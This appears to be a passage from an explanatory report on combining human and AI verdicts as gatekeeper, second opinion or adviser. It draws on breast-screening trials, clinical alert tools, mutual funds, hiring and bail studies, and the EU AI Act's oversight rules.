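| Chance of disease | No AI | AI as gatekeeper | AI as second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 33% | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 21.7 | 23.2 | 11.5 |

The gatekeeper suits low-risk patients because most of them are healthy, so it prevents many unnecessary treatments and there is little disease for it to miss. The second opinion suits high-risk patients because it gives the specialist another chance to catch disease. Dai and Singh prove that, at every level of risk, the second opinion leads to at most as many missed diagnoses as the gatekeeper and at least as many unnecessary treatments.

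Between the two, using no AI can have the lowest cost. Dai and Singh give the range in this example as 31% to 35%, although their cost formulas put the upper end nearer 37%. They find this result surprising because these patients are the hardest to classify and should benefit most from extra information. They attribute it to anchoring.

Most of this range has a simpler explanation than anchoring. The specialist is the more informative judge, with an odds ratio of 64 compared with the AI's 53. As shown earlier, the more informative judge should decide alone in a middle band of K, which here corresponds exactly to a risk of 31% to 35%. Anchoring accounts only for the remaining two percentage points. If the AI were the more informative judge, it should decide alone in the same band, but the model leaves out that option. The choice makes little difference in this example, since dropping the AI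 reduces the cost by at most about 1.5%.

Many eye specialists worry that a gatekeeper will cause more missed diagnoses. In the model, a gatekeeper can also reduce them, if the AI detects more disease than the specialist and its positive result persuades a doubtful specialist. With the figures above, this happens only when the chance of disease is over 65%, so it does not apply to screening.

Dai and Singh also applied the model to the records of 210 people examined for glaucoma, an eye disease, of whom 47 had it. They assumed that specialists detect only 60% of cases and the AI 85% to 95%. If a missed case costs three times as much as an unnecessary treatment, using a highly sensitive AI as a second opinion cuts costs by 38% to 68% compared with no AI. If the two errors cost the same, an AI gatekeeper does better, cutting costs by 25% to 45%. These savings are simulated and depend heavily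 on the assumed 60% detection rate for specialists.

### AI in place of one reader

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either sees something suspicious, a panel discusses whether to recall the woman. Each reader is thus a spotter, able to send a mammogram to the panel but not to recall the woman alone. The ScreenTrustCAD study at a Stockholm hospital gave an AI the same role. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists who could see the AI's findings made the final decision. The researchers could then work out how each combination of first readers would have performed.

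| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | False alarms | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased panel discussions by 21%, but recalls fell by 4% and the number of cancers found rose by 4%. Recalls could fall because the panel dismissed most of the additional flags. The hospital has used an AI-supported radiologist for routine screening since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023).

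In the table, adding the AI to two radiologists found 19 more cancers and caused 68 more false alarms, or about 3.6 per additional cancer. Adding two radiologists to the AI found 23 more cancers but caused 832 more false alarms, or about 36 per additional cancer. Even in the AI-alone arrangement, a panel of radiologists reviewed the AI's 3,162 flags and reduced them to 861 recalls.

The panels seem to have trusted the AI less than a colleague. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a later analysis of the trial, in which panels recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for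 Breast Cancer* reports that 1,886 AI-only flags led to 19 cancer diagnoses, while 1,858 flags by a single radiologist led to 9. An AI-only flag was therefore about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, even though the panels acted on it a third as often.

These figures don't show whether the panel should have recalled more of the AI's cases. The panel knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong, and it may have picked out the few obvious cancers and correctly dismissed the rest. Judging its decisions requires knowing how many of the women it dismissed later developed cancer, which the researchers had not yet analysed when they published the figures in March 2025.

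A British study suggests that arbitration panels dismiss some real cancers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used old scans from 50,000 women with long follow-up, and 22 readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. Replacing the second reader with AI kept sensitivity and specificity within 5% of their usual level. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer appeared before or at the next screening. Panels make this mistake with human readers too. In a Norwegian programme without AI, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that women whom a panel had cleared were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared.

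### Fewer readings for scans that look normal

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a 10 went to two, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. They decided whether to recall a patient, and the AI could neither order nor forbid a recall. It could, however, remove the second reader, which took away one chance of a recall.

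MASAI provides the strongest evidence on missed cancers because it assigned women at random and followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper bound is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. The trial therefore shows that interval cancers did not become much more common with AI, but it does not show that they became rarer.

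Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to counts published by ecancer, a cancer news site, screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with as many interval cancers as the other group, it would have detected 78% of its cancers, so most of the improvement came from finding additional cancers at screening.

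Some of those additional cancers would probably have been found in a later screening round, and treating them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them was a kind of false alarm, though it doesn't appear as one in any trial's results. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell which cancers are which. Encouragingly, the interval cancers in the AI group included fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48). The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

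The German study PRAIM used a weaker signal, in which the AI marked scans that looked clearly healthy as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, but radiologists still read them and could send them to a panel. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, 260,739 of them with AI support. The AI marked 57% of all scans as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading those scans, compared with 30 seconds for scans without a label. This may be because the scans marked normal were easier to read, because radiologists read them less carefully, or both.

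Radiologists read every scan in PRAIM, so its data show what would have happened if the AI had been a gatekeeper whose "normal" label ruled out a recall. In the AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. The gatekeeper would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm but missed those 20 cancers, which is about 94 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that, compared with screening without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower, and cancer detection 16.7% higher instead of 17.6% higher. Radiologists would also have had 57% fewer scans to read.

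### A second look after people have said no

The AI in PRAIM also checked scans that radiologists had judged unsuspicious. If it rated one as highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could reject the alert, and a panel made the final decision even if the radiologist accepted it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and the discovery of 204 cancers, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI-supported group. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the rejected alerts.

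Overall, PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and some used it for the scans marked normal and switched to their usual software for the rest. The unadjusted cancer detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so the size of the estimated increase depends on the adjustment, although several checks gave similar results.

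More than half of the additional cancers detected in PRAIM had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Detection of these early cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Many early cancers in the milk ducts never become dangerous, so the higher detection rate may overstate the benefit to women. PRAIM has not reported interval cancers.

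Clinics in Hungary used AI only as an extra reader. Two radiologists read each scan as usual, with a third to settle disagreements. If they decided against a recall and the AI disagreed, another radiologist reviewed the scan and made the final decision. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports that in routine use the AI flagged 1,186 of 15,953 scans. Radiologists recalled 48 of the women whose scans were flagged, and 11 had cancer. Detection rose by 5% and recalls by 4%.

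Ng and colleagues calculated that a stricter cut-off would have found 10 of the 11 cancers, with 457 flags instead of 1,186 and 24 recalls instead of 48. The more lenient cut-off therefore needed 729 more reviews and 24 more recalls to find one more cancer. This agrees with the earlier result that a spotter needs a stricter standard than an AI deciding alone.

### One AI in several roles

The studies above used different AIs in different countries, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the AI's role. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) came closest, comparing 17 ways of using one AI on the scans of the same 10,889 women in the GEMINI study in Aberdeen. The AI worked live as an extra reader, as in Hungary, and the researchers simulated most of the other arrangements from its recorded results.

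| Arrangement | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags scans that people have cleared | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both say no | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both of these together | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The first row matches the prediction for a spotter, with more cancers found and more recalls. In the second row, two negative verdicts end the process, so the second reader can no longer cause a recall. This reduces false alarms, as predicted for a gatekeeper, but the results show no sign of the expected increase in missed cancers. However, routine screening included only 106 cancers, too few to reliably detect a loss of one or two per cent, and the women's three-year follow-up isn't available yet.

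GEMINI also simulated something close to the hybrid confirmation tree, with a second person reading only the disputed scans. With the AI's strictest cut-off, this reduced reading by 44% and recalls by 5.8%, but missed one of the cancers that two human readers had found. All the simulated results assume that radiologists would read as they did before, even if the AI had taken over most of the easy scans.

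The combined arrangement did well because its two cut-offs let the AI block some recalls at one end of its scale and prompt others at the other end. Earlier tests of PRAIM's AI also showed that this approach can improve the joint result even when the AI alone is less accurate than a radiologist. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI alone had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points below a radiologist's and a specificity 2.0 points below. When the AI decided only the clear cases and left the rest to the radiologist, joint sensitivity was 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's alone and specificity was 1.0 point higher.

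### What an additional cancer costs

The number of false alarms for each additional cancer puts the different uses of AI on one scale.

| Use of the AI | Additional false alarms | Additional cancers found | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that radiologists accepted, PRAIM | 337 | 204 | 1.7 |
| Extra reader in routine use, Hungary | 37 | 11 | 3.4 |
| Third first reader, ScreenTrustCAD | 68 | 19 | 3.6 |
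| Extra reader, GEMINI | 44 | 11 | 4.0 |

These figures are similar even though the AIs and countries differed. They also show that people and AI missed different cancers, since an AI that made the same mistakes as the radiologists would have found nothing new. The table doesn't include the cancers that both missed.

In every row, a person decided which of the AI's flags justified a recall. If the extra reader in GEMINI had been a true spotter, all 1,345 women it flagged would have come back for tests, with 1,334 false alarms for the 11 known cancers. That is 121 false alarms per cancer instead of 4, though the real ratio would be somewhat lower if the radiologists dismissed flags for any women who had cancer. Human review therefore makes a spotter practical where disease is rare, even though reviewers probably dismiss a few of the AI's correct flags. The review can be quick, as radiologists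 in GEMINI dealt with 63% of the flags within 30 seconds each.

A veto involves a different trade-off. In PRAIM, treating the AI's "normal" result as final would have prevented 94 false alarms for each cancer missed. A programme that considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore want both the veto and the reviewed flags. One that considers it 200 times as bad should want only the flags, unless radiologists could use the time saved by the veto to find more cancers elsewhere.

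### Why the trials are hard to compare

The next table sets the main studies side by side. Each compares screening with AI to the local programme without it.

| Study | What the AI's verdict did | Who decided on recall | Cancers found | Recalls | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI for one reader | Sent scans to a panel | Two radiologists | +4% | −4% | Not reported |
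| MASAI | Set the number of readers | Radiologists | +29% | Specificity unchanged | 1.55 v. 1.76 per 1,000 |
| PRAIM | Labelled scans and raised alerts, neither binding | Panel | +18% | −2.5%, possibly chance | Not reported |
| Hungary, routine use | Sent scans for another review | One radiologist | +5% | +4% | Not reported |
| GEMINI, extra reader | Sent scans for another review | Two or three readers | +10% | +11% | Not reported |

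These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the arrangements, because the programmes had very different results without AI. Radiologists working without it recalled 2.9% of women and found 4.5 cancers per 1,000 in ScreenTrustCAD, compared with 3.8% and 5.7 in PRAIM, and 7.7% and 14.9 in Hungary. An extra reader has fewer cancers left to find in a programme that already recalls as many women as Hungary's. Women are also screened every three years in Aberdeen and every two in Hungary, so the cancers have had different lengths of time to grow.

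The studies also differ in method. MASAI compared randomly chosen groups, ScreenTrustCAD and GEMINI compared verdicts on the same women, and PRAIM compared groups that the radiologists had chosen. Retrospective studies can't observe what a panel would have done with a flag that only the AI raised. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a retrospective Dutch study in which one reader and an AI would have increased recalls from 1,244 to 2,112. When ScreenTrustCAD tested a similar pair with a live panel, recalls fell.

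The AI's cut-off may also matter more than its role, and a cut-off set in the laboratory can need changing in the clinic. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in older data from the same site, and the hospital had no time to recalibrate it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found that Google's system also needed a new cut-off when it moved from past scans to current ones at 12 British sites. No study has yet randomly assigned women to the same AI in two different roles.

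### Language models that check clinicians

Outside imaging, clinicians have begun to use language models to check their diagnoses and treatment plans. Dai and Singh cite a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which tested an AI chatbot with 50 physicians. Using the chatbot did not significantly improve diagnoses, largely because physicians often dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The chatbot's output was advice and did not count as a vote in the decision, and the physicians' reaction resembles the dominance trap described earlier.

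OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, tested a more active check in 2025. Their tool, AI Consult, reviewed the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at a red alert before they could continue, but could disagree with it. The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups.

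If the clinician's plan is treated as the proposal, a red alert vetoes it only until the clinician has read the alert. The reviewers rated the clinicians' final decisions, so the fall in errors already accounts for any good plans that clinicians made worse because of an alert, but not for the time they spent on unnecessary alerts. The benefit also depended on active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool, which is consistent with the earlier point that people tend to ignore advice they are free to dismiss.

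## Evidence from investment, hiring and courts, and the errors that leave no record

A screening programme learns about many of the cancers it missed, because the women later develop symptoms. Most organisations never find out what became of the proposals they turned down, so tests of the theory outside medicine are rare. Mutual funds, which pool savers' money to buy shares, are an exception, because their reports list what they bought and stock market prices show how the shares they didn't buy performed.

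### Mutual funds

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, ran the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's predictions, using records of 153,457 decisions to buy shares by 609 American funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar worked out each fund's decision rule from descriptions by the investment research company Morningstar. A single manager ran 324 of the funds. In 233, several managers decided together, which Csaszar treated as unanimity. In the other 52, each manager could buy shares alone, which is a polyarchy.

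A purchase counted as a wrong approval if the share did worse over the next quarter than the average share the fund could have bought. Failing to buy a share that did better than that average counted as a wrong rejection. Larger gains and losses counted for more. Csaszar then compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios with the same number of shares from the same list. In the table, zero means as many errors as a typical random portfolio, and each unit is one standard deviation.

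| Decision rule | Shares bought per quarter | Wrong rejections | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 15.9 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Single manager | 15.3 | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| Polyarchy | 26.1 | −0.28 | +0.28 |

As predicted, polyarchies bought more shares, missed fewer good ones and bought more bad ones than funds run by unanimity. These differences remained after Csaszar controlled for the funds' size, investment style and sensitivity to the market. The two errors roughly cancelled out under every rule, so no rule picked shares better than chance overall. This fits the earlier result that the two roles are equally good when K is 1, because missing a dollar of gain costs a fund as much as losing a dollar.

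The random portfolios held as many shares as the real ones, so the polyarchies' extra purchases can't explain their pattern of errors. For a given number of purchases, a fund can miss fewer gains and suffer more losses only if it buys shares that rise and fall more. The polyarchies therefore seem to have chosen more volatile shares, perhaps because one enthusiast could get a share bought even when others disagreed.

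The decision rules were not randomly assigned, and Csaszar assumed unanimity where Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together. The study also excluded funds run by an algorithm, so it covers only human decisions. It supports the arithmetic of the two rules, but it can't show how a person behaves when an AI has the other vote.

### Screening new ventures

MIT Solve runs competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 228 people decide which of 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 health competition should go to the next round. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, was an adviser. Each person judged some entries under two of three conditions: no AI, the AI's verdict alone, and its verdict with written reasons.

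| | All entries passed | Passed when the AI said pass | Passed when the AI said fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68% | 78% | 62% |
| With the AI's verdict | 62% | 88% | about 40% |
| With its verdict and reasons | 57% | 88% | about 35% |

The AI passed only 42% of the entries, partly because the researchers had set its cut-off to match the organisers' aim of removing more than half. About 33% of entries would have passed if the AI had been a gatekeeper alongside the people who worked alone, and about 78% if it had been a spotter. Advice changed the pass rate by 6 to 11 percentage points, while switching between the two binding roles would have changed it by about 45.

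A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people screened better with either kind of advice than without it. Written reasons made them follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further. The effect was strongest where the AI rejected an entry on a matter of opinion. People working alone passed 76% of those entries, while people who saw only the verdict passed 56% and people who also saw reasons passed 45%. Lane and colleagues found signs that the reasons may lead people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. Organisers would have difficulty noticing such a loss, because most rejected ventures disappear from a competition's records.

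### Screening job applicants

In a Ghanaian teaching programme, an AI that alone decided whom to interview did better than people, but the same AI helped little as an adviser. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, studied 697 applications to the programme, which sends graduates to poor rural schools. Applicants wrote six short essays, and those who scored at least 18 out of 30 could attend an assessment day. GPT-4 and a human evaluator both graded every application. The researchers then chose at random whether the evaluator's original grade, the evaluator's grade after seeing the AI's, or the AI's own grade would count.

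| Share of all applicants | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with AI advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the assessment day | 59% | 65% | 89% |
| Attended | 28% | 33% | 47% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 26% | 38% |
| Accepted it | 15% | 17% | 26% |

When only the AI's grade counted, the AI alone decided who was invited, but it was a gatekeeper for jobs because the assessors also had to approve. They did not know whose grade had earned each applicant the invitation. The AI was a lenient gatekeeper, which is the better kind under the earlier calculations when a careful second judge follows. It also ranked applicants better. Among those with the ten highest ranks in each group (63 people, because of ties), 71% received offers when the AI had graded them and 33% when an evaluator had. An offer reflects only the assessors' opinion, though, and the study did not measure how well the new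 teachers taught.

The figures in the table for evaluators with AI advice are all close enough to those for evaluators alone that the differences could be due to chance. When evaluators and the AI disagreed about an essay, the evaluators' final grade differed from the AI's 81% of the time. They changed their grade in 62% of cases where the AI's was lower, but in only 23% of cases where it was higher. Yet two evaluators who graded the same essay agreed only 44% of the time. Many applicants had used AI to write their essays. Evaluators became more suspicious of these essays as they read more of them, and overrode the AI's grade more often when grading them.

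Other experiments used AI to gather evidence. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report on their skills. Two of the authors are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes it. In their first experiment, the AI acted as an adviser to recruiters. All 1,108 applicants for technical jobs had completed the AI interview, and chance determined whether the recruiter who considered them saw the report. A hiring manager then interviewed the recruiters' choices without knowing whether the recruiter had seen the report. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

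In the second experiment, Aka and colleagues invited 25,536 applicants for a junior programming job to take the AI interview before a recruiter considered them. Three-quarters didn't complete it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted those 19,133 people but ignored them, so the interview worked as a gatekeeper for applicants whom the AI had never assessed. About 54% of the finalists in the AI interview group passed the last interview, compared with 34% in a group that faced no AI interview. With only 35 finalists in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

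The applicants who drop out at this stage may include some of the best. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with over 3,000 job applicants. According to Aka and colleagues, requiring an AI-assessed recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, with the largest losses among women and the most qualified applicants. In their own data, however, Aka and colleagues found little connection between dropping out and an applicant's predicted chance of passing the interview.

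In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. They also led to 18% more people starting work and 17% more staying at least 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The people hired were no less productive. More offers with no fall in quality suggest that recruiters had been turning away good applicants because human interviews gave them poorer evidence.

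The results for advisers remain mixed. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 résumés and found that those given a better AI were less accurate than those given a worse one, because they put in less effort. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cites a study of 15 service companies where managers who made more exceptions to job-test results hired people who did worse on average. None of these experiments let an AI hire someone people had rejected, so they provide no direct evidence on spotters in hiring.

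### What the records leave out

The results for finalists and new employees cover only people who were selected. To see how much this can hide, suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications, half of them good. The officer and the AI approve applications at the same rates as in the running example, and their errors are independent.

| Votes | Good applicants | Bad applicants | Loan with a gatekeeper? | Loan with a spotter? |
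|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 360 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the AI approves | 90 | 40 | No | Yes |
| Only the officer approves | 40 | 90 | No | Yes |
| Both reject | 10 | 360 | No | No |

With a gatekeeper, the lender makes 370 loans, of which 2.7% are bad. It turns away 140 good applicants, and nobody follows them up. With a spotter, it makes 630 loans, of which 22% are bad, and turns away only 10 good applicants. Both arrangements make 150 mistakes, but the loan records show only 10 of the gatekeeper's and 140 of the spotter's, which makes the gatekeeper look more accurate.

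The records also give a distorted picture of the AI's accuracy. With a gatekeeper, every loan on the books has the AI's approval, so the lender can't use its loans to estimate the AI's approval rate for either good or bad applications. With a spotter, the AI approved 50 of the 140 bad loans. Its approval rate for bad applications therefore looks like 36% instead of the true 10%, because the loan records leave out the 360 bad applications that both judges rejected.

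These gaps may influence which roles organisations give to AI. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay on AI in management, argues that organisations will give AI authority where they can measure its performance, rather than where the task demands the deepest reasoning. An organisation that measures only what it approved will tend to give AI the power to veto.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

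A lender can approve some applications that it would normally reject and see whether the borrowers repay. Choosing at random from all 630 of the gatekeeper's rejections would be expensive, because 490 of them are bad. The two roles differ only on the 260 applications with split votes, half of which are good, so the lender could instead apply the spotter's rule to a random tenth of its applications. This would add about 13 good loans and 13 bad ones per 1,000 applications. If each bad loan costs $8,000, as before, the test would cost about $104,000, so it makes sense to keep the test loans small.

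Employers can run such tests more cheaply, because an extra interview costs much less than a bad hire. The Ghanaian experiment was one. Because chance determined whose grade counted, some applicants the evaluators would have rejected reached the assessment day, and many did well.

A randomised test can compare the two roles without following up any rejected applicants. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each role. The two groups contain about the same number of good applicants, although the number is unknown. If the spotter's group produces 490 good loans and the gatekeeper's 360, the gatekeeper must have turned away about 130 more good applicants. Suppose it also made 130 fewer bad loans. The lender can then estimate the cost of each kind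 of mistake and choose a role, even though it doesn't know how many good applicants either role rejected in total.

A lender with a spotter may already have the data to calculate how a gatekeeper would have performed. Its loans include every loan that a gatekeeper would have allowed, so it only needs a record of both votes on every application. A lender with a gatekeeper can't do the reverse, because it never made the loans on which the two judges disagreed. The calculation also fails if the AI goes first as a spotter and the officer never reads the applications it approves.

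Researchers can also estimate missing outcomes by comparing reviewers who differ in leniency, a method often used to study judges. Suppose a lender assigns applications to its officers at random. For every 1,000 applications, a strict officer makes 500 loans, of which 50 are bad, and a lenient one makes 600, of which 100 are bad. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the 100 extra loans include 50 bad ones, so half of the applicants whom only the strict officer would reject are good. But if the lenient officer is also worse at assessing applicants, the comparison mixes the effects of leniency and inaccuracy.

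This method becomes harder to use when one AI replaces many officers, because an AI with a single cut-off treats all similar applicants alike. The lender would have to vary the cut-off deliberately. It also cannot rely on finding out how rejected applicants fared elsewhere, since other lenders that use the same AI may have rejected them too. In hiring, Aka and colleagues looked up job applicants on LinkedIn five months later. They found that 16% of those who had skipped the AI interview had new jobs, compared with 21% of those who had failed it and 41% of those whom recruiters had shortlisted. They attribute the gap between the first two groups mainly to how actively people were looking for work, so a new job elsewhere is weak evidence of a wrong rejection.

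Where no test is possible, the lender can still calculate upper and lower limits on the number of good applicants it turned away. With a gatekeeper, it made 360 good loans, but any number of the 630 applicants it rejected could have been good. If outside data suggest that 40% to 60% of all applicants are good, there were 400 to 600 good applicants, so the gatekeeper arrangement must have turned away 40 to 240 of them, or 10% to 40%. This range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that the lender is turning away almost no good applicants.

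### Judges with and without a risk score

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether to require cash bail, a deposit that an arrested person must pay the court to be released, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment, which is much simpler than a modern AI system, uses the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judge saw the formula's recommendation in randomly chosen cases but made the decision in every case, so the formula was an adviser. Researchers can use this design even where the law requires a person to make the final decision.

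If the proposal is to release someone without cash bail, wrongly rejecting it means demanding bail from a person who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. That mistake leaves no record, because nobody can observe how the person would have behaved without bail.

Seeing the score changed the judges' decisions only slightly. Their decisions matched it in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75% when they had. They granted signature bonds in about three-quarters of cases either way, and their accuracy did not improve significantly when they saw the score.

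Giving the score a binding role would have changed far more. When judges decided without the score, they and the score both favoured a signature bond in 54.1% of cases. The judge alone favoured one in 20.7%, and the score alone in 9.4%. As a gatekeeper, the score would have reduced signature bonds from 75% of cases to 54%. As a spotter, it would have raised them to 84%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the score would have performed if it had made every decision. The trial didn't test this, so they calculated upper and lower limits on its performance. The limits were narrow enough to be useful because, in most disagreements, the judge had released the person without cash bail and the person's later behaviour was on record. The missing outcomes that mattered came mainly from the 9.4% of cases where only the score favoured a signature bond. The score alone would have made significantly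 more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, largely because it would have led to cash bail for many people who didn't need it.

A large language model deciding in place of the judges also did worse than they did. In the Ghanaian experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 chose better than the evaluators. The trial with judges covered one county. The study dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

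### Strict rules and learning

An organisation also learns from the proposals it approves, and a strict rule gives it fewer to learn from. Csaszar connects the two kinds of error to the choice between exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (making the most of familiar ones). Organisations in fast-changing markets should worry more about wrong rejections, because each one is a new option they never tried. Those in stable markets should worry more about wrong approvals, which can disrupt a business that already works. Csaszar's examples of strict rules include those at Procter & Gamble and IBM. New product ideas at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before reaching the chief executive, and any department at IBM in its mainframe era could veto another's project. Earlier, in 2007, Knudsen and Levinthal applied Sah and Stiglitz's ideas to the search for new options.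 The mutual-fund study did not measure learning.

Suppose 100 businesses of an unfamiliar kind apply for loans, and the loan officer and the AI each independently approve 30% of them. The lender makes 9 loans if the AI is a gatekeeper and 51 if it is a spotter. If a fifth of the borrowers default, the lender can estimate the default rate to within about 26 percentage points from 9 loans and about 11 from 51. The 9 loans are also less typical of the whole group, because the officer and the AI both approved them.

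The value of this information can change which role is best. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a K of 4, the lender also learns something worth $500 for later decisions from every loan, good or bad. The net cost of a bad loan falls from $8,000 to $7,500, and the cost of turning away a good customer rises from $500 to $1,000. K falls to (0.2 × 7,500) ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or about 1.9, which is too low for the gatekeeper to be the best choice. If the information from each loan is worth more than $1,200, K falls below 1 and the spotter becomes better than the gatekeeper.

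The lender learns less from each further loan of the same kind, so K rises again as the lender gains experience. A lender entering a new market might therefore start with a spotter and small loans, and change to a gatekeeper once it has a reliable estimate of the default rate.

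## Legal limits on the AI's role

Some laws restrict how an organisation may combine a person's verdict with an AI's, so it can't always choose the arrangement with the lowest expected loss. These laws often restrict one act, such as refusing a treatment, but not the opposite act. An AI's role also depends on the act, as in Lemonade's claims system, so a law against refusals by AI alone still allows an insurer to use the AI as a spotter for payments.

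### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on human oversight, requires developers to design these systems so that the people in charge can disregard, override or reverse the AI's output in any particular situation. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

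An officer who can reverse any of the AI's decisions but reads none of them isn't voting on them, so the AI in effect decides alone. For lending and hiring, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A lender could therefore use a gatekeeper or a spotter, as long as someone has the power to overturn its decisions. Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* add that this person needs enough training and authority to use that power.

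Article 14 does fix the combination rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Acting on a match therefore needs three approvals, counting the AI's, and each person has a veto. The Act's introductory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, give the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason.

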